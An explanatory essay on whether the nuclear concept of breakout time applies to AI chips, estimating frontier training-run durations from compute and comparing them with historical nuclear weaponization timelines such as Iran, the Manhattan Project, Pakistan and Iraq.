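# From AI Chips to a Frontier Model: What Else a Breakout Needs and How Long It Takes

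## What does breakout time mean for AI chips?

In nuclear non-proliferation policy, breakout time is the shortest time a country would need, once it decides to do so, to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. Writers on AI governance have borrowed the term for countries that hold many AI chips, the specialised processors used to train large AI models. The closest AI counterpart is the shortest time from a decision to break out to possession of a trained frontier model, one about as capable as the best in existence at a stated date. The comparison is natural because inspectors can count chips, much as they count centrifuges, and dividing the computation needed for training by the chips' combined speed gives a rough date. But a country needs more than chips to produce a model, just as it needs more than enriched uranium to build a bomb.

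### The nuclear term

Less than 1 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the part that is fissile, meaning it can sustain the chain reaction in a bomb. Enrichment raises that share by spinning uranium in gas form in centrifuges, which separate the lighter uranium-235 from the heavier uranium-238. Fuel for power reactors typically contains less than 5 percent uranium-235 and weapons-grade uranium about 90 percent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026). Weaponization turns weapons-grade material into a usable weapon. Engineers convert the gas to metal, cast and machine a core, surround it with explosives that compress it evenly, and fit the device to a missile or aircraft.

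Breakout time ends when a country has enough enriched gas, by convention one "significant quantity", which is before weaponization is complete. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate, defines a significant quantity as 25 kilograms of uranium-235 contained in highly enriched uranium (Moore, 2025, *The IAEA’s “Significant Quantity”*). According to the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran’s Nuclear Program* (2020), people often mistake breakout time for the time to a finished weapon, which makes the danger look closer than it is. The paper adds that breakout time measures a country's capacity, not its government's intentions.

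Breakout time depends mainly on how much enrichment capacity a country has and how far it has already enriched its stock. Enriching uranium to 20 percent uranium-235 takes about 90 percent of the effort of enriching it to 90 percent, according to the Arms Control Association, so a country with a stock of 20 percent material has already done most of the work. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran capped both its centrifuges and its stock, which kept its breakout time at a year or more. By May 2025, long after Iran had breached those caps, the US Defense Intelligence Agency put its breakout time at "probably less than one week", the Congressional Research Service reports.

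Policymakers like breakout time because it measures how long they would have to intervene. The AI literature calls this period the response window, the time other states have to act after a secret advance begins.

### How chips become a model

An AI chip performs many simple arithmetic operations in parallel. Engineers call one of these operations a FLOP, and a model's training compute is the total number of FLOPs used to train it. Because chips differ in speed, analysts often measure a stock of chips in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing power of one Nvidia H100. A cluster is a large group of chips in a data centre, often many thousands, connected by a fast network so that they can work as one machine.

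A training run is the long computation in which a cluster turns data into a model, which is a very large set of numbers called weights. During pre-training, the long stage on general data, a program feeds in text, compares the model's prediction of the next fragment with the actual one, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this across a vast body of text. The resulting model can continue a passage but is a poor assistant. In post-training, developers train it further on worked examples and scored tasks, strengthening whatever produced the better attempts, until it follows instructions, reasons through problems and carries out actions.

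The compute used to train AI models has grown quickly. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, puts the training compute of OpenAI's GPT-4 at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, ten thousand times that of GPT-2. Dividing such a total by the speed a cluster achieves in practice gives the length of the training run. Most discussions of AI breakout rely on this calculation.

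Running a model takes far less computing power than training it. Anyone who obtains the weights, suitable software and some chips can therefore use the model without the cluster that trained it.

### What corresponds to what

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) contains the fullest version of the uranium comparison, in an appendix. The nuclear industry mines uranium ore, concentrates it into a powder called yellowcake, and enriches it to a low or high grade. Similarly, factories turn raw materials into chips, and developers use those chips to train models that fall below or above some level of capability. Both processes are slow, expensive and possible to monitor, and their products have both peaceful and harmful uses.

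Sastry and colleagues explain in a footnote that, in the analogy with uranium enrichment, a chip corresponds to a centrifuge and a data centre to an enrichment plant, because chips are where the process happens. Data is the material being processed, and the trained model corresponds to enriched uranium. Loose versions of the analogy wrongly treat chips as the uranium.

They also list where the comparison with nuclear material fails. A model has a much wider range of uses than enriched uranium, so having one is weaker evidence of what the owner plans. Chips give off no radiation, so inspectors can't use one of the methods that trace nuclear material across borders. Nothing in nuclear history resembles the release of model weights.

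Uranium enriched to 90 percent is weapons-grade no matter who enriched it, and the work that breakout time leaves out happens during or after enrichment. With AI, much of the omitted work comes before the main training run: making the cluster reliable, getting the software to work on it, assembling data, and settling the training recipe (the design choices, settings and stages that turn compute into a model). A developer who gets the recipe wrong can finish the run on schedule and still end up with a mediocre model. So a chip count can be used to estimate when the run will end, but the developer will have a capable model by that date only if the recipe is good.

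### Objections to the comparison

Critics say AI lacks what political scientists call an "excludable" input, one that its owner can keep from others. *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, cites smuggled Nvidia chips in China, efficiency gains that reduce the need for chips, and above all the fact that people can copy technical knowledge indefinitely, while uranium is finite.

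The objection looks overstated when applied to chips. Belfield notes that each of the dual-use goods that nuclear exporters control has 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide, whereas many steps in making advanced chips have one to three. Smuggling shows that a count of chips may be wrong, which is a serious problem for an inspector, but people would hardly smuggle chips if they did not matter. The efficiency point is stronger, because Belfield's case assumes that the best models will need ever more compute, and he concedes that better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, would weaken it.

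Copying is harder to answer because the word covers two different things. One is copying knowledge, such as papers, design choices, or what a departing employee remembers. Sastry and colleagues cite studies of nuclear history that found access to weapons-design information has often not been enough for a country to build a bomb. Countries commonly lacked tacit knowledge, which is skill that people learn by doing and struggle to write down. If training frontier models depends on similar skill, published methods will reduce the time a newcomer needs but not eliminate it.

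People can also copy the finished weights, and the nuclear reply does not work in that case. A thief with a bomb blueprint still needs uranium, but a thief with the weights no longer needs to train the model. Sastry and colleagues write that public weights would let a person with moderate expertise bypass the compute that training requires. In *AI and the A-bomb*, Klyman and Piliero (2024) accept that both technologies depend on finite physical inputs, but add that little can stop the spread of an openly released model and that users can cheaply strip out its safeguards by further training. A breakout time calculated from chips therefore applies only to states that train a model themselves.

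Even a crude, old nuclear weapon changes how other states treat its owner, while AI Frontiers argues that the usefulness of AI rises with performance and has no comparable step. Physics and the IAEA define the endpoint for nuclear breakout time, but writers have to choose one for AI, and they choose differently. The glossary of *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) uses "dangerous AI capabilities" or certain AI activities, without specifying which. A forum post of September 2026, *AI breakout time*, uses fully autonomous self-improvement or the ability to carry out biological attacks. These endpoints are closer to the harm that people fear. A trained model as good as the best of a given date is an easier endpoint to check and a better one for measuring delay, though a state could reach it without becoming dangerous or become dangerous before reaching it.

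The same post warns that the last stretch of a breakout may go faster than the stretch before it, because AI models already help researchers build their successors. Uranium is different, since having half the enriched uranium for a bomb does not in itself speed up production of the rest. The post's author would aim for a breakout time of two to three years, hoping that the true figure would be at least one. That margin is a judgement rather than a measurement, but the reasoning is sound, because a straight-line estimate will tend to overstate how long a breakout would take.

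Despite these failures, breakout time is still useful as a borrowed concept, provided that anyone who quotes a figure also states the end point and the starting stock. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear precedent and found that much of this use does not depend on close similarity, such as borrowing concepts or identifying policies that would not carry over to AI.

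### A target that stands still and one that moves

"Reaching the frontier" can mean reaching a fixed level of capability or matching the best model of the day, which is a moving target. The two definitions can give very different breakout times for the same country. Suppose a newcomer sets out in January 2027 to match the best model of that month and succeeds in January 2029. It has reached its fixed target, but if other developers kept working, its model is two years behind the frontier.

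A fixed target gets easier to reach as algorithms and hardware improve, so a capability that only the richest developers can afford today will later come within reach of actors with less compute, as Sastry and colleagues observe. The moving target advances as fast as the leading developers do.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, puts this into a small model. A follower trails the leader by a capability gap $G$. It gains ground through its own research, at speed $a$, and through diffusion, the spread of the leader's ideas, which closes a fraction $\delta$ of the gap each month. If the leader halts with the gap at $G_0$, the follower draws level after

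$$T^* = \frac{1}{\delta}\ln\left(1 + \frac{\delta G_0}{a}\right)$$

months. Diffusion is strong while the gap is wide and fades as it narrows, so the end of the chase depends on the follower's own research. If the leader keeps moving at a steady speed $v$, the gap drifts towards $(v - a)/\delta$ instead. A leader at least as fast as the follower's own research then never loses its lead, however long the chase lasts.

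In Gan's worked example, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that has halted. Compute keeps growing during the halt, so a follower that waits two years before starting to cheat needs only 5.74 months. Gan presents these numbers as an illustration, not as estimates for any real country, so the model's structure is more useful than the values. As $a$ shrinks towards zero, $T^*$ grows without limit, so a country that can only imitate gets close to a frozen frontier but never reaches it. The model also has no separate term for building a cluster or learning to run one, so it describes a practised follower better than a beginner.

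An agreement to pause development keeps the frontier from advancing, as intended. This also makes cheating easier, because a cheater has to match the best model from when the agreement was signed rather than one that keeps improving.

### Who is breaking out, and which steps overlap

Developers with the same chips have different breakout times, depending on their experience. An experienced developer has already trained a frontier model and has the staff, code and data ready. A near-frontier developer has trained models somewhat behind the best. A newcomer has trained neither kind of model at scale, however many chips it owns.

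For all of them, the total wait depends on the critical path, the chain of steps that cannot overlap. For a Sunday roast, for example, the oven takes 15 minutes to heat, then the meat cooks for 90 and rests for 15, for a total of two hours. The potatoes take 50 minutes, but they cook at the same time as the meat, so they don't add to the total. If the cook has no roasting tin and spends 40 minutes fetching one, dinner is only 25 minutes late, because the oven heats during 15 of those minutes.

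Nuclear estimates work the same way. When the Iran deal was concluded, US intelligence estimated that weaponization would take a year, and enriching the uranium would also have taken about a year. The Congressional Research Service explains that analysts assumed Iran could do both in parallel, so they estimated about one year for a bomb. By spring 2022, US officials estimated that enrichment could take as little as a week, but weaponization would still take about a year, so the total time to a bomb had barely changed.

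A state can hire staff and gather data while builders fit out the data centre. But it cannot start the main training run until the cluster and software work, and most post-training has to wait for a pre-trained model. The total delay is therefore longer than the training run alone, but shorter than the sum of the times needed for each missing ingredient. An experienced developer with a working cluster has already done most of the preparation, so the time calculated from its chips should be close to the total. A newcomer must also learn from trial runs and failures, which it cannot do until it has working machines.

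## How long would the training run itself take?

The main training run is the easiest step to time, because its length depends on only five numbers:

$$\text{time} = \frac{\text{training compute}}{\text{number of chips} \times \text{peak speed} \times \text{utilisation} \times \text{availability}}$$

Peak speed is how many FLOPs a chip can perform per second under ideal conditions. No chip sustains that speed in practice, because it spends part of its time waiting for data from its own memory or from other chips. Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve on useful training work while the run is going. Availability is the share of calendar time in which the run makes progress, and breakdowns that stop the cluster reduce it.

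### A baseline of 145 days

The largest training run with a public estimate is Grok 4's, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the computing power behind AI models, estimates that the run used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 25 times Belfield's figure for GPT-4. An H100 has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers.

Suppose a developer has 100,000 H100s, achieves 40 percent utilisation and never loses a day to breakdowns. Its cluster performs

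$$10^{5} \times 10^{15} \times 0.4 \times 1 = 4 \times 10^{19}$$

useful FLOPs per second. Dividing 5 × 10²⁶ by that number gives 1.25 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 145 days. Ten times as many chips cut the time to a tenth, and a model that needs ten times the compute takes ten times as long:

| Number of H100s | Run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Run of 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4 years | 40 years |
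| 100,000 | 145 days | 4 years |
| 1,000,000 | 14 days | 145 days |

The 40 percent utilisation figure is a common assumption. *Compute Forecast*, from the forecasting project AI 2027, also uses it, and it fits the best-documented large run, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Epoch AI's 2024 analysis of how far training could grow put that run at 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP on 16,000 H100s over 72 days. With 40 percent utilisation and full availability, the formula also gives 72 days, though the match is partly luck because the inputs are rounded.

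Grok 4 itself is a rougher check. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used 246 million H100-hours, which would take 100,000 chips about 103 days. That is consistent with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP only if utilisation was about 56 percent or xAI did some of the work with 8-bit numbers, which an H100 handles about twice as fast. Epoch warns that both estimates rest largely on xAI's public statements, which are often vague.

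Other developers may achieve less than 40 percent utilisation. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) assume 15 to 35 percent for pre-training on the H800, which has the same peak speed as the H100 but slower memory and slower connections to other chips. At those rates the baseline run would take 165 to 386 days. They assume even lower utilisation for reinforcement learning, the part of post-training in which the model learns from scored attempts, because the model spends much of that stage generating answers.

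Training compute, the numerator, is harder to pin down than anything in the denominator. No comparable public estimate exists for the closed frontier models of 2026. When developers disclose little, Epoch AI infers training compute from benchmark scores, and its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average for models whose compute it knew. Its figures for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 differ by even more. A 2025 list gives 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but Epoch AI's separate work on OpenAI's spending put the run at 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, which would come to between two and nine times as much at 40 percent utilisation.

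Frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so it takes about 17 months to grow tenfold. If that trend has held since Grok 4, the right-hand column of the table is a fair guess for the largest runs at the end of 2026. But it may not have held. Epoch AI says GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, an exception to OpenAI's pattern of using about 100 times more with each generation.

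### Small stocks and large ones

The more chips a developer has, the more the total time depends on preparation rather than on the run itself. Suppose everything the developer must do before the run starts takes six months. With 10,000 chips, the total rises from 4 years to 4.5, so an error of a month or two in the estimate of preparation hardly matters. With 100,000 chips, the total more than doubles, from 145 days to almost 11 months. With a million, it rises from two weeks to six and a half months, nearly all of it preparation.

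Removing chips has a similarly uneven effect. Removing half of a 10,000-chip stock adds four years to the baseline run, while removing half of a million-chip stock adds two weeks. A chip cap therefore lengthens breakout time far more if it is low.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that five leading developers each used between 0.6 and 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. A developer that put all of its chips into one training run would have to stop serving customers and running experiments. In 2025, OpenAI used roughly half of its compute to serve users and half for research and development. A government could order a developer to suspend customer services, but the chips would still need a network that let them work on one model.

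A state that has not yet installed its chips would wait longer. Epoch AI estimates that a data centre for hundreds of thousands of chips typically takes one to two years to build. xAI built its first Colossus cluster, with over 100,000 H100s, in 122 days. Even that exceptionally fast build took more than eight times as long as the baseline run would take on a million chips, and a million-chip site would presumably take longer to build.

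### Experiments and abandoned runs

The formula covers only the final run, which produces the model a developer releases. Before it, researchers train many smaller models to compare designs and settings, use existing models to generate training data, and sometimes train large models that are never released. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas described such experiments as essential before a long pre-training run. A developer who discovers a bad design choice only at the end of the baseline run has lost 145 days.

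The best-known estimate of this hidden compute is Epoch AI's, for OpenAI in 2024. Epoch used press reports of documents that OpenAI had shown to investors. The documents listed $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute, the latter being one year's share of a cost spread over several years. Epoch assumed the cost was spread over two years, so it counted $2 billion of research spending for 2024, for a total of $5 billion. It estimated the cost of the final runs separately. For GPT-4.5 it multiplied the likely number of chips by the length of the run and the hourly rental price, and for other models it used their estimated training compute. The final runs came to about $500 million, or 10 percent of the total. The documents dated from September 2024 and included projections for the last quarter, so the $5 billion isn't an audited figure.

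Denain and Wu made the same estimate for MiniMax and Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese developers that disclosed their compute spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Final runs took 22.6 percent of research and development compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3 percent at Z.ai, against 9.6 percent at OpenAI. MiniMax's figure depends heavily on a guess about one video model. Without its family of video models, the share falls to about 12 percent.

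These shares translate into time if a developer does all its research on the same chips. With 100,000 H100s, the whole programme would take about four years at OpenAI's ratio, with the baseline run filling the last 145 days, and 21 months at MiniMax's ratio. A million chips would supply the same chip time in about five months at OpenAI's ratio and two months at MiniMax's, but the work might take longer because researchers often need the result of one experiment to design the next. Denain and Wu caution that their shares measure money rather than FLOPs, and that chips do less useful work per hour during experiments than during a final run. This matters little for elapsed time, because an hour on a chip counts the same however much work the chip does.

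Four years is too pessimistic for a state that wants a single model. OpenAI's budget also paid for research on later products, and a follower can skip experiments whose results it already knows. Denain and Wu point out that followers should therefore devote a larger share of their compute to final runs. MiniMax fits that prediction but Z.ai doesn't, and Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle the question. More recent accounts don't help much. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* calculates that at least 66 percent of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to training, research and internal use, but that figure combines final runs with experiments.

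An experienced developer has already done most of these experiments, but a newcomer should expect to use at least as much chip time on experiments as on the final run, and probably several times as much. Even MiniMax, which devoted the largest share of the three to final runs, spent more than three times as much on other research compute.

### Why developers avoid very long runs

A sensible developer wouldn't start the four-year run on 10,000 chips, although the arithmetic behind it is correct. Chips and training methods improve so fast that a developer who waited and then did a shorter run would finish with a better model.

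Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, worked out how long is too long. They imagine a developer with a fixed budget and a deadline $T$, who must choose a time $S$ to buy chips and start training. The computing power that a dollar buys grows at a rate $g$, so the total compute by the deadline is proportional to

$$e^{gS}(T - S).$$

The first factor is the speed of the chips and the second is the time left to use them. Waiting raises the speed by a fraction $g$ per year but uses up a fraction $1/(T-S)$ of the remaining time. The gain and the loss are equal when

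$$T - S = \frac{1}{g},$$

and that is the best length for the run. With more time left than $1/g$, the developer gains by waiting. With less, it should already have started.

In 2022, Sevilla and colleagues estimated that hardware progress alone made runs longer than 3.6 years pointless. Better algorithms and rising budgets are also reasons to start later, so their growth rates add to $g$ and shorten the limit. The limit fell to 1.2 years when they included algorithms, and to 6.5 months when they also included budgets. They took their growth rate for algorithms from older research on image recognition and suspected that it was too low.

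More recent growth rates give a tighter limit. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) uses annual growth of 1.37-fold for computing power per dollar, threefold for algorithms and 3.5-fold for spending on frontier runs. Their natural logarithms, 0.31, 1.10 and 1.25, add up to a $g$ of about 2.67 per year, which gives a limit of about 4.5 months. The 145-day baseline run slightly exceeds it.

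Spending may not belong in the sum. Epoch AI leaves it out because a developer can add newly bought chips partway through a run, so it doesn't need to delay the run until its budget grows. Epoch's limit on the length of a run is 8.6 months, with a range of 6.1 to 14.2. Epoch also found, from 38 large language models, that the length of frontier training runs has grown by a factor of about 1.4 each year since 2020. If that trend continues, runs would reach the limit around May 2027, with plausible dates ranging from August 2025 to September 2029.

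All these limits apply to companies that can keep buying chips. If an agreement or export controls prevent a state from adding to its stock, it gains nothing by waiting for better hardware or a bigger budget, but it can still gain by waiting for better methods. If those alone improve threefold a year, $1/g$ is about 11 months.

Improvements in training methods considerably shorten the wait for a state with a small stock of chips. With 10,000 H100s, a state that started the baseline run today would finish in four years. If it waited 16 months, methods would have improved more than fourfold, the run would take 11 months, and the state would have an equally capable model 27 months from today. It could use the chips for experiments in the meantime. This assumes that progress continues at the same pace and that the state can learn the new methods, which it may not be able to do if developers keep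 them secret. For a small stock, a breakout time calculated from today's methods is therefore an overestimate unless an agreement also slows research on training methods or keeps the results from spreading.

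## How long does a bomb take once the uranium is ready?

Breakout estimates for both chips and uranium cover the step that outsiders can count. There is far more evidence on how long the remaining work takes for bombs than for AI models. *Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold* (2026), a study by Levite and Dalton for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, reports that some thirty states explored acquiring nuclear weapons between the 1950s and the 1980s. Estimates of the time from having the uranium to having a bomb range from hours to about a year, depending heavily on how much of the work a country has already done.

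### Work that can start early

Physicists have to design the weapon and calculate how it should behave before anyone makes its core. Engineers can try out the explosives and electronics in a "cold test", which uses no fissile material and so produces no nuclear explosion. A government that wants a usable weapon, and not just a test explosion, must also train soldiers to guard, move and aim it.

Of the jobs needed for a first device, only making the core and the final assembly have to wait for weapons-grade uranium. Suppose the other jobs take $A$ months, the jobs that need the uranium take $B$ months, and the weapons team starts work $h$ months before the uranium is ready. The gap between uranium and bomb is then

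$$\text{gap} = \max(A - h,\ 0) + B.$$

US officials estimated in 2022 that Iran would need a year for weaponization. *Steps to Weaponization*, from FDD, a Washington think tank that favours a hard line on Iran, suggests that Iran might move its weapons-grade uranium perhaps only two months before the bomb was finished. If the uranium is needed for just those two months, $A$ is 10 and $B$ is 2. Once the uranium is ready, a team that starts that day needs another 12 months, one that started six months earlier needs 6, and one that started ten months earlier needs 2. The two inputs come from different analysts with different assumptions, so the result is only an illustration.

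The gap shrinks further if a country makes the core as well and merely stops short of putting the weapon together. Levite and Dalton place states on a scale according to how far they have gone, with times that they call rough estimates:

| What the state has | Time to a weapon |
|---|---|
| General nuclear technology and no weapons plan | More than 2 years |
| A deliberate but reversible weapons option | More than 6 months |
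| Programmes for fissile material, basic weaponization and delivery | 3 to 6 months |
| The separate parts of a crude first weapon | Weeks |
| Finished cores and explosive packages, stored apart | Hours to days |

Levite and Dalton place India and Pakistan in the last of these positions during the 1990s. Japan has no known weapons programme, but they think it could probably build a bomb within months because it has had many of the necessary technologies since the 1970s.

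### The estimates for Iran

More estimates have been published for Iran than for any other country, but they are easy to misread because some cover only the time to get the uranium ready and others cover everything up to a finished bomb. The Congressional Research Service gives separate figures for the two, while press reports often give only the total. Reuters reported in May 2026 that, before the United States and Israel bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, US intelligence had put the total at three to six months, according to JNS's *Iran still 9-12 months from acquiring nuclear weapon* (2026). After the bombing, the estimate rose to nine to twelve months, and a second war that began in February 2026 had not changed it.

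| Date of estimate | Uranium for one bomb | Weaponization | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015, under the nuclear deal | At least 1 year | 1 year | About 1 year, with both in parallel |
| Spring 2022 | As little as 1 week | About 1 year | About 1 year |
| Shortly before June 2025 | Less than 1 week | Not published | 3 to 6 months |
| After June 2025, and again in May 2026 | Not published | Not published | 9 to 12 months |

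If the uranium would have taken less than a week in mid-2025, weaponization must have accounted for nearly all of the three to six months. That is at most half of the year that officials had allowed for it in 2022. Iran may have made progress in between. The annual US threat assessment for 2024 stated that Iran was not doing the key work needed for a testable device, and the Congressional Research Service notes that other assessments from 2024 and 2025 lack that sentence. Or the analysts may have been timing something easier, such as a cruder bomb. The State Department official who gave the one-year figure said it allowed for known gaps in Iran's knowledge. General Mark Milley, then the top US military officer, told Congress in March 2023 that Iran would need "several months" to produce a weapon, without explaining his assumptions.

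Three months may also have been too short. According to the Congressional Research Service, IAEA reports indicate that Iran has neither a workable weapon design nor a suitable system for setting off the explosives, and that it may lack experience in making uranium metal. However, the estimates could be too long for a state in a hurry, because they come from countries that already have nuclear weapons. Levite and Dalton warn that analysts there tend to judge by their own countries' experience, which may be decades old and reflect different standards of caution and reliability.

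We can infer little about weaponization from the increase after June 2025, because the strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be working. Iran would have needed time to replace them, and the published range doesn't separate that time from the rest. Israel also killed leading Iranian nuclear scientists. David Albright, a former UN inspector, argued that this made an Iranian bomb less certain to work. "Knowledge can't be bombed, but know-how certainly can be destroyed," he said, as quoted in Ynet's *Despite war, Iran could still build nuclear weapon within a year*.

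The 2026 war left the estimate unchanged partly because US forces aimed mostly at conventional military targets. Iran also still appears to have about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, enough for ten bombs if enriched further. The IAEA has been unable to check this, and in November 2026 it reported that it could not rule out that Iran had diverted nuclear material from peaceful use, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*. An October 2026 update from the Congressional Research Service describes the current timeline for weaponization as unclear.

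News reports often use "breakout time" to mean the whole path to a bomb. Particle.news' *U.S. Intelligence Says Iran’s Nuclear Breakout Time Remains Unchanged* applies the term to the nine to twelve months and defines it as the time to make the fuel and build a usable device. By that definition, Iran's breakout time just before the 2025 strikes was at least twelve times as long as it was in the strict sense.

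### What happened in four programmes

The US Manhattan Project produced two kinds of bomb during the Second World War, and each design was ready at about the same time as its material. The project's weapons laboratory opened at Los Alamos, New Mexico, in 1943. By early 1945, designers there had settled the simpler design, a gun that fired one piece of uranium into another, months before there was enough enriched uranium for it. They were confident enough to skip testing the bomb, and the United States dropped it on Hiroshima on 6 August 1945, within weeks of making the last of the uranium parts.

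The other design, implosion, uses explosives to squeeze a core of plutonium, the other material that can fuel a bomb. Implosion was a secondary project until 1944, when measurements showed that the gun would not work with plutonium from reactors. Los Alamos reorganised around the problem that August and tested an implosion device on 16 July 1945, after about eleven months of intense work that built on more than a year of earlier research. The gap between having enough plutonium and testing the device was again only weeks.

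South Africa prepared even further ahead. Levite and Dalton recount that in 1977 the Soviet Union and the United States discovered South Africa readying a nuclear test site in the Kalahari desert, before it had produced any highly enriched uranium. Both governments pressed it to stop, and it never used the site. It was waiting for uranium rather than a weapon design, and completed its first bomb in 1979, once its enrichment plant had made enough. It later built five more. All six were gun-type bombs.

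Pakistan started its weapons programme in 1972 and, by most accounts, carried out its first cold test in 1983, with design help from China. It was still accumulating weapons-grade uranium at that point. The weapons team worked alongside the enrichment programme for about a decade, so the time between having enough uranium and being able to build a bomb was probably short. Outsiders can't date either event precisely, since Pakistan held no full nuclear test until 1998.

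Iraq, by contrast, had uranium before it had a finished weapon design. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Saddam Hussein's government ordered a crash programme to make one bomb within about six months. The plan was to take highly enriched uranium from the fuel of research reactors, which the IAEA inspected only about twice a year. Scientists still had to extract the uranium and finish the design. The Gulf War stopped them in January 1991, so nobody knows how long they would have needed.

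The six-month target is poor evidence of what was possible. Levite and Dalton cite Iraq's nuclear scientists as an example of insiders who promised their leader a technically infeasible pace, apparently to win his approval. Even so, Iraq is the best historical match for a country that suddenly acquires the controlled material and hasn't prepared to use it. It had a large nuclear programme and a ruler who gave the bomb high priority, but too much work remained to meet the deadline.

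### Can people learn it from documents?

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argue that published information has not removed most of the delay, because building nuclear weapons also depends on tacit knowledge, which is "embodied in people rather than words, equations, or diagrams". They base this on the historical record and designers' recollections. If designers stopped work and trained no successors, they suggest, the weapons would in a qualified sense be uninvented, and a country that later wanted them would have to do something closer to inventing them again than to copying them.

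The history of Los Alamos offers some support. In an article in The Independent, MacKenzie and Spinardi write that the project's physicists first expected the hard part to be making the plutonium or enriched uranium. Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the laboratory because designing the bomb would be too easy. Los Alamos ended up with several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

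The Soviet Union is a more doubtful example. It obtained a detailed description of the US plutonium bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs and tested a close copy in August 1949, four years after the first US test. The Soviet Union spent most of those four years building reactors and producing plutonium, and it had enough for a bomb only shortly before the test. The delay is therefore weak evidence that documents are not enough to build a bomb quickly.

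In the US government's Nth Country Experiment, named after the unknown next country to get the bomb, physicists tried to design a "credible" nuclear weapon from public sources. The Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California gave the task to two physicists with new doctorates in spring 1964 and let them use its computers. A third joined in 1965, and one of the original pair left in 1966. The physicists had a rough design by the end of 1965 and a draft of the final report by December 1966, after about three person-years of work, according to the National Security Archive (2025), which publishes declassified US documents. They chose implosion because it was the more interesting problem, and noted that they could have finished a gun design much sooner.

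It is less certain that their bomb would have worked than popular accounts suggest. Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the Nth Country Experiment*, points out that censors removed the technical verdict from the report. The remaining text includes a critique by two Livermore scientists, who disagreed with some of the team's numbers after doing their own calculations and thought its confidence in the size of the explosion was unwarranted. When Wellerstein wrote, the main evidence of success was one participant's memory of a compliment from a senior colleague. The National Security Archive has since published better evidence. James Frank, the weapons designer who edited the report, openly described the experiment as a success in briefings afterwards, and a State Department notice called the design workable. The calculations behind those judgements are still secret.

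The conditions of the experiment were also favourable. Frank told one audience that he doubted just any three physicists could have done it, since these were in the top quarter of US physics PhDs. They also knew from the start that a bomb was possible, unlike the scientists at Los Alamos. They built nothing, and in their report they assumed that a real country would have explosives plants, workshops, a reactor and several hundred employees. They estimated that the plutonium facilities alone would cost about $60 million in 1960s prices.

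Livermore's precautions also fit MacKenzie and Spinardi's account. The laboratory let the physicists communicate with its supervising committee only in writing, because an expert's raised eyebrow could have revealed that an idea was wrong. An apprentice designer gets such hints every day, but a newcomer working from documents has to find the same mistakes by calculation or experiment, which takes longer.

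The evidence suggests that tacit knowledge slows a determined state but does not stop it from building a crude bomb. Every country that tested a nuclear device before 2006 got a nuclear explosion on its first attempt. North Korea's first test, in 2006, produced less than a kiloton, far below the Hiroshima bomb. Countries usually prepare until they expect a test to succeed, so this record is better evidence that they can build a bomb than of how long it takes them. Experience probably matters more for a compact warhead or a reliable arsenal than for a crude bomb. Wellerstein thinks the hardest thing to acquire is confidence that a design will work as expected, and notes that American and Soviet designers gained it from thousands of test explosions.

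### Can good scientists fail under bad managers?

*Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (Jacques Hymans, 2012) instead attributes the delay to how governments run their programmes. By Hymans's count, all seven countries that began a dedicated weapons programme before 1970 succeeded, after about seven years on average. Of the ten that began later, only three succeeded, and they took about 17 years. One would expect the opposite if the spread of knowledge and better technology were decisive.

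Hymans blames the kind of state that tried to build a bomb. Large technical projects depend on scientists who can report problems honestly, judge one another's work and plan beyond the next deadline. Rulers who treat state institutions as personal property tend to destroy those habits by promoting loyal people, threatening others and demanding quick results. Staff then hide failures and pursue whatever impresses the ruler. Iraq is one of his main examples. Hymans attributes China's success in 1964, despite its poverty and political turmoil, partly to senior officials who protected the scientists from interference.

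Tighter export controls on nuclear technology from the 1970s onwards and Israel's bombing of Iraq's reactor in 1981 may also have slowed the later programmes. Three successes are also too few for a reliable average. Most importantly, Hymans times the whole project, and producing the fissile material usually takes up most of that time. A badly run country might take 17 years to get a bomb but need only the last few months to build it once it has the uranium.

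His argument is still relevant to weaponization, the last stage, which requires different specialists to fit their work together. Levite and Dalton say this coordination is especially hard for people who have never done it, and that experts inside a programme may underestimate both the difficulty and the time needed. In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article in the CIA's journal, Dennis lists physicists, money, fissile material and institutions able to manage a large construction project among the requirements for a bomb.

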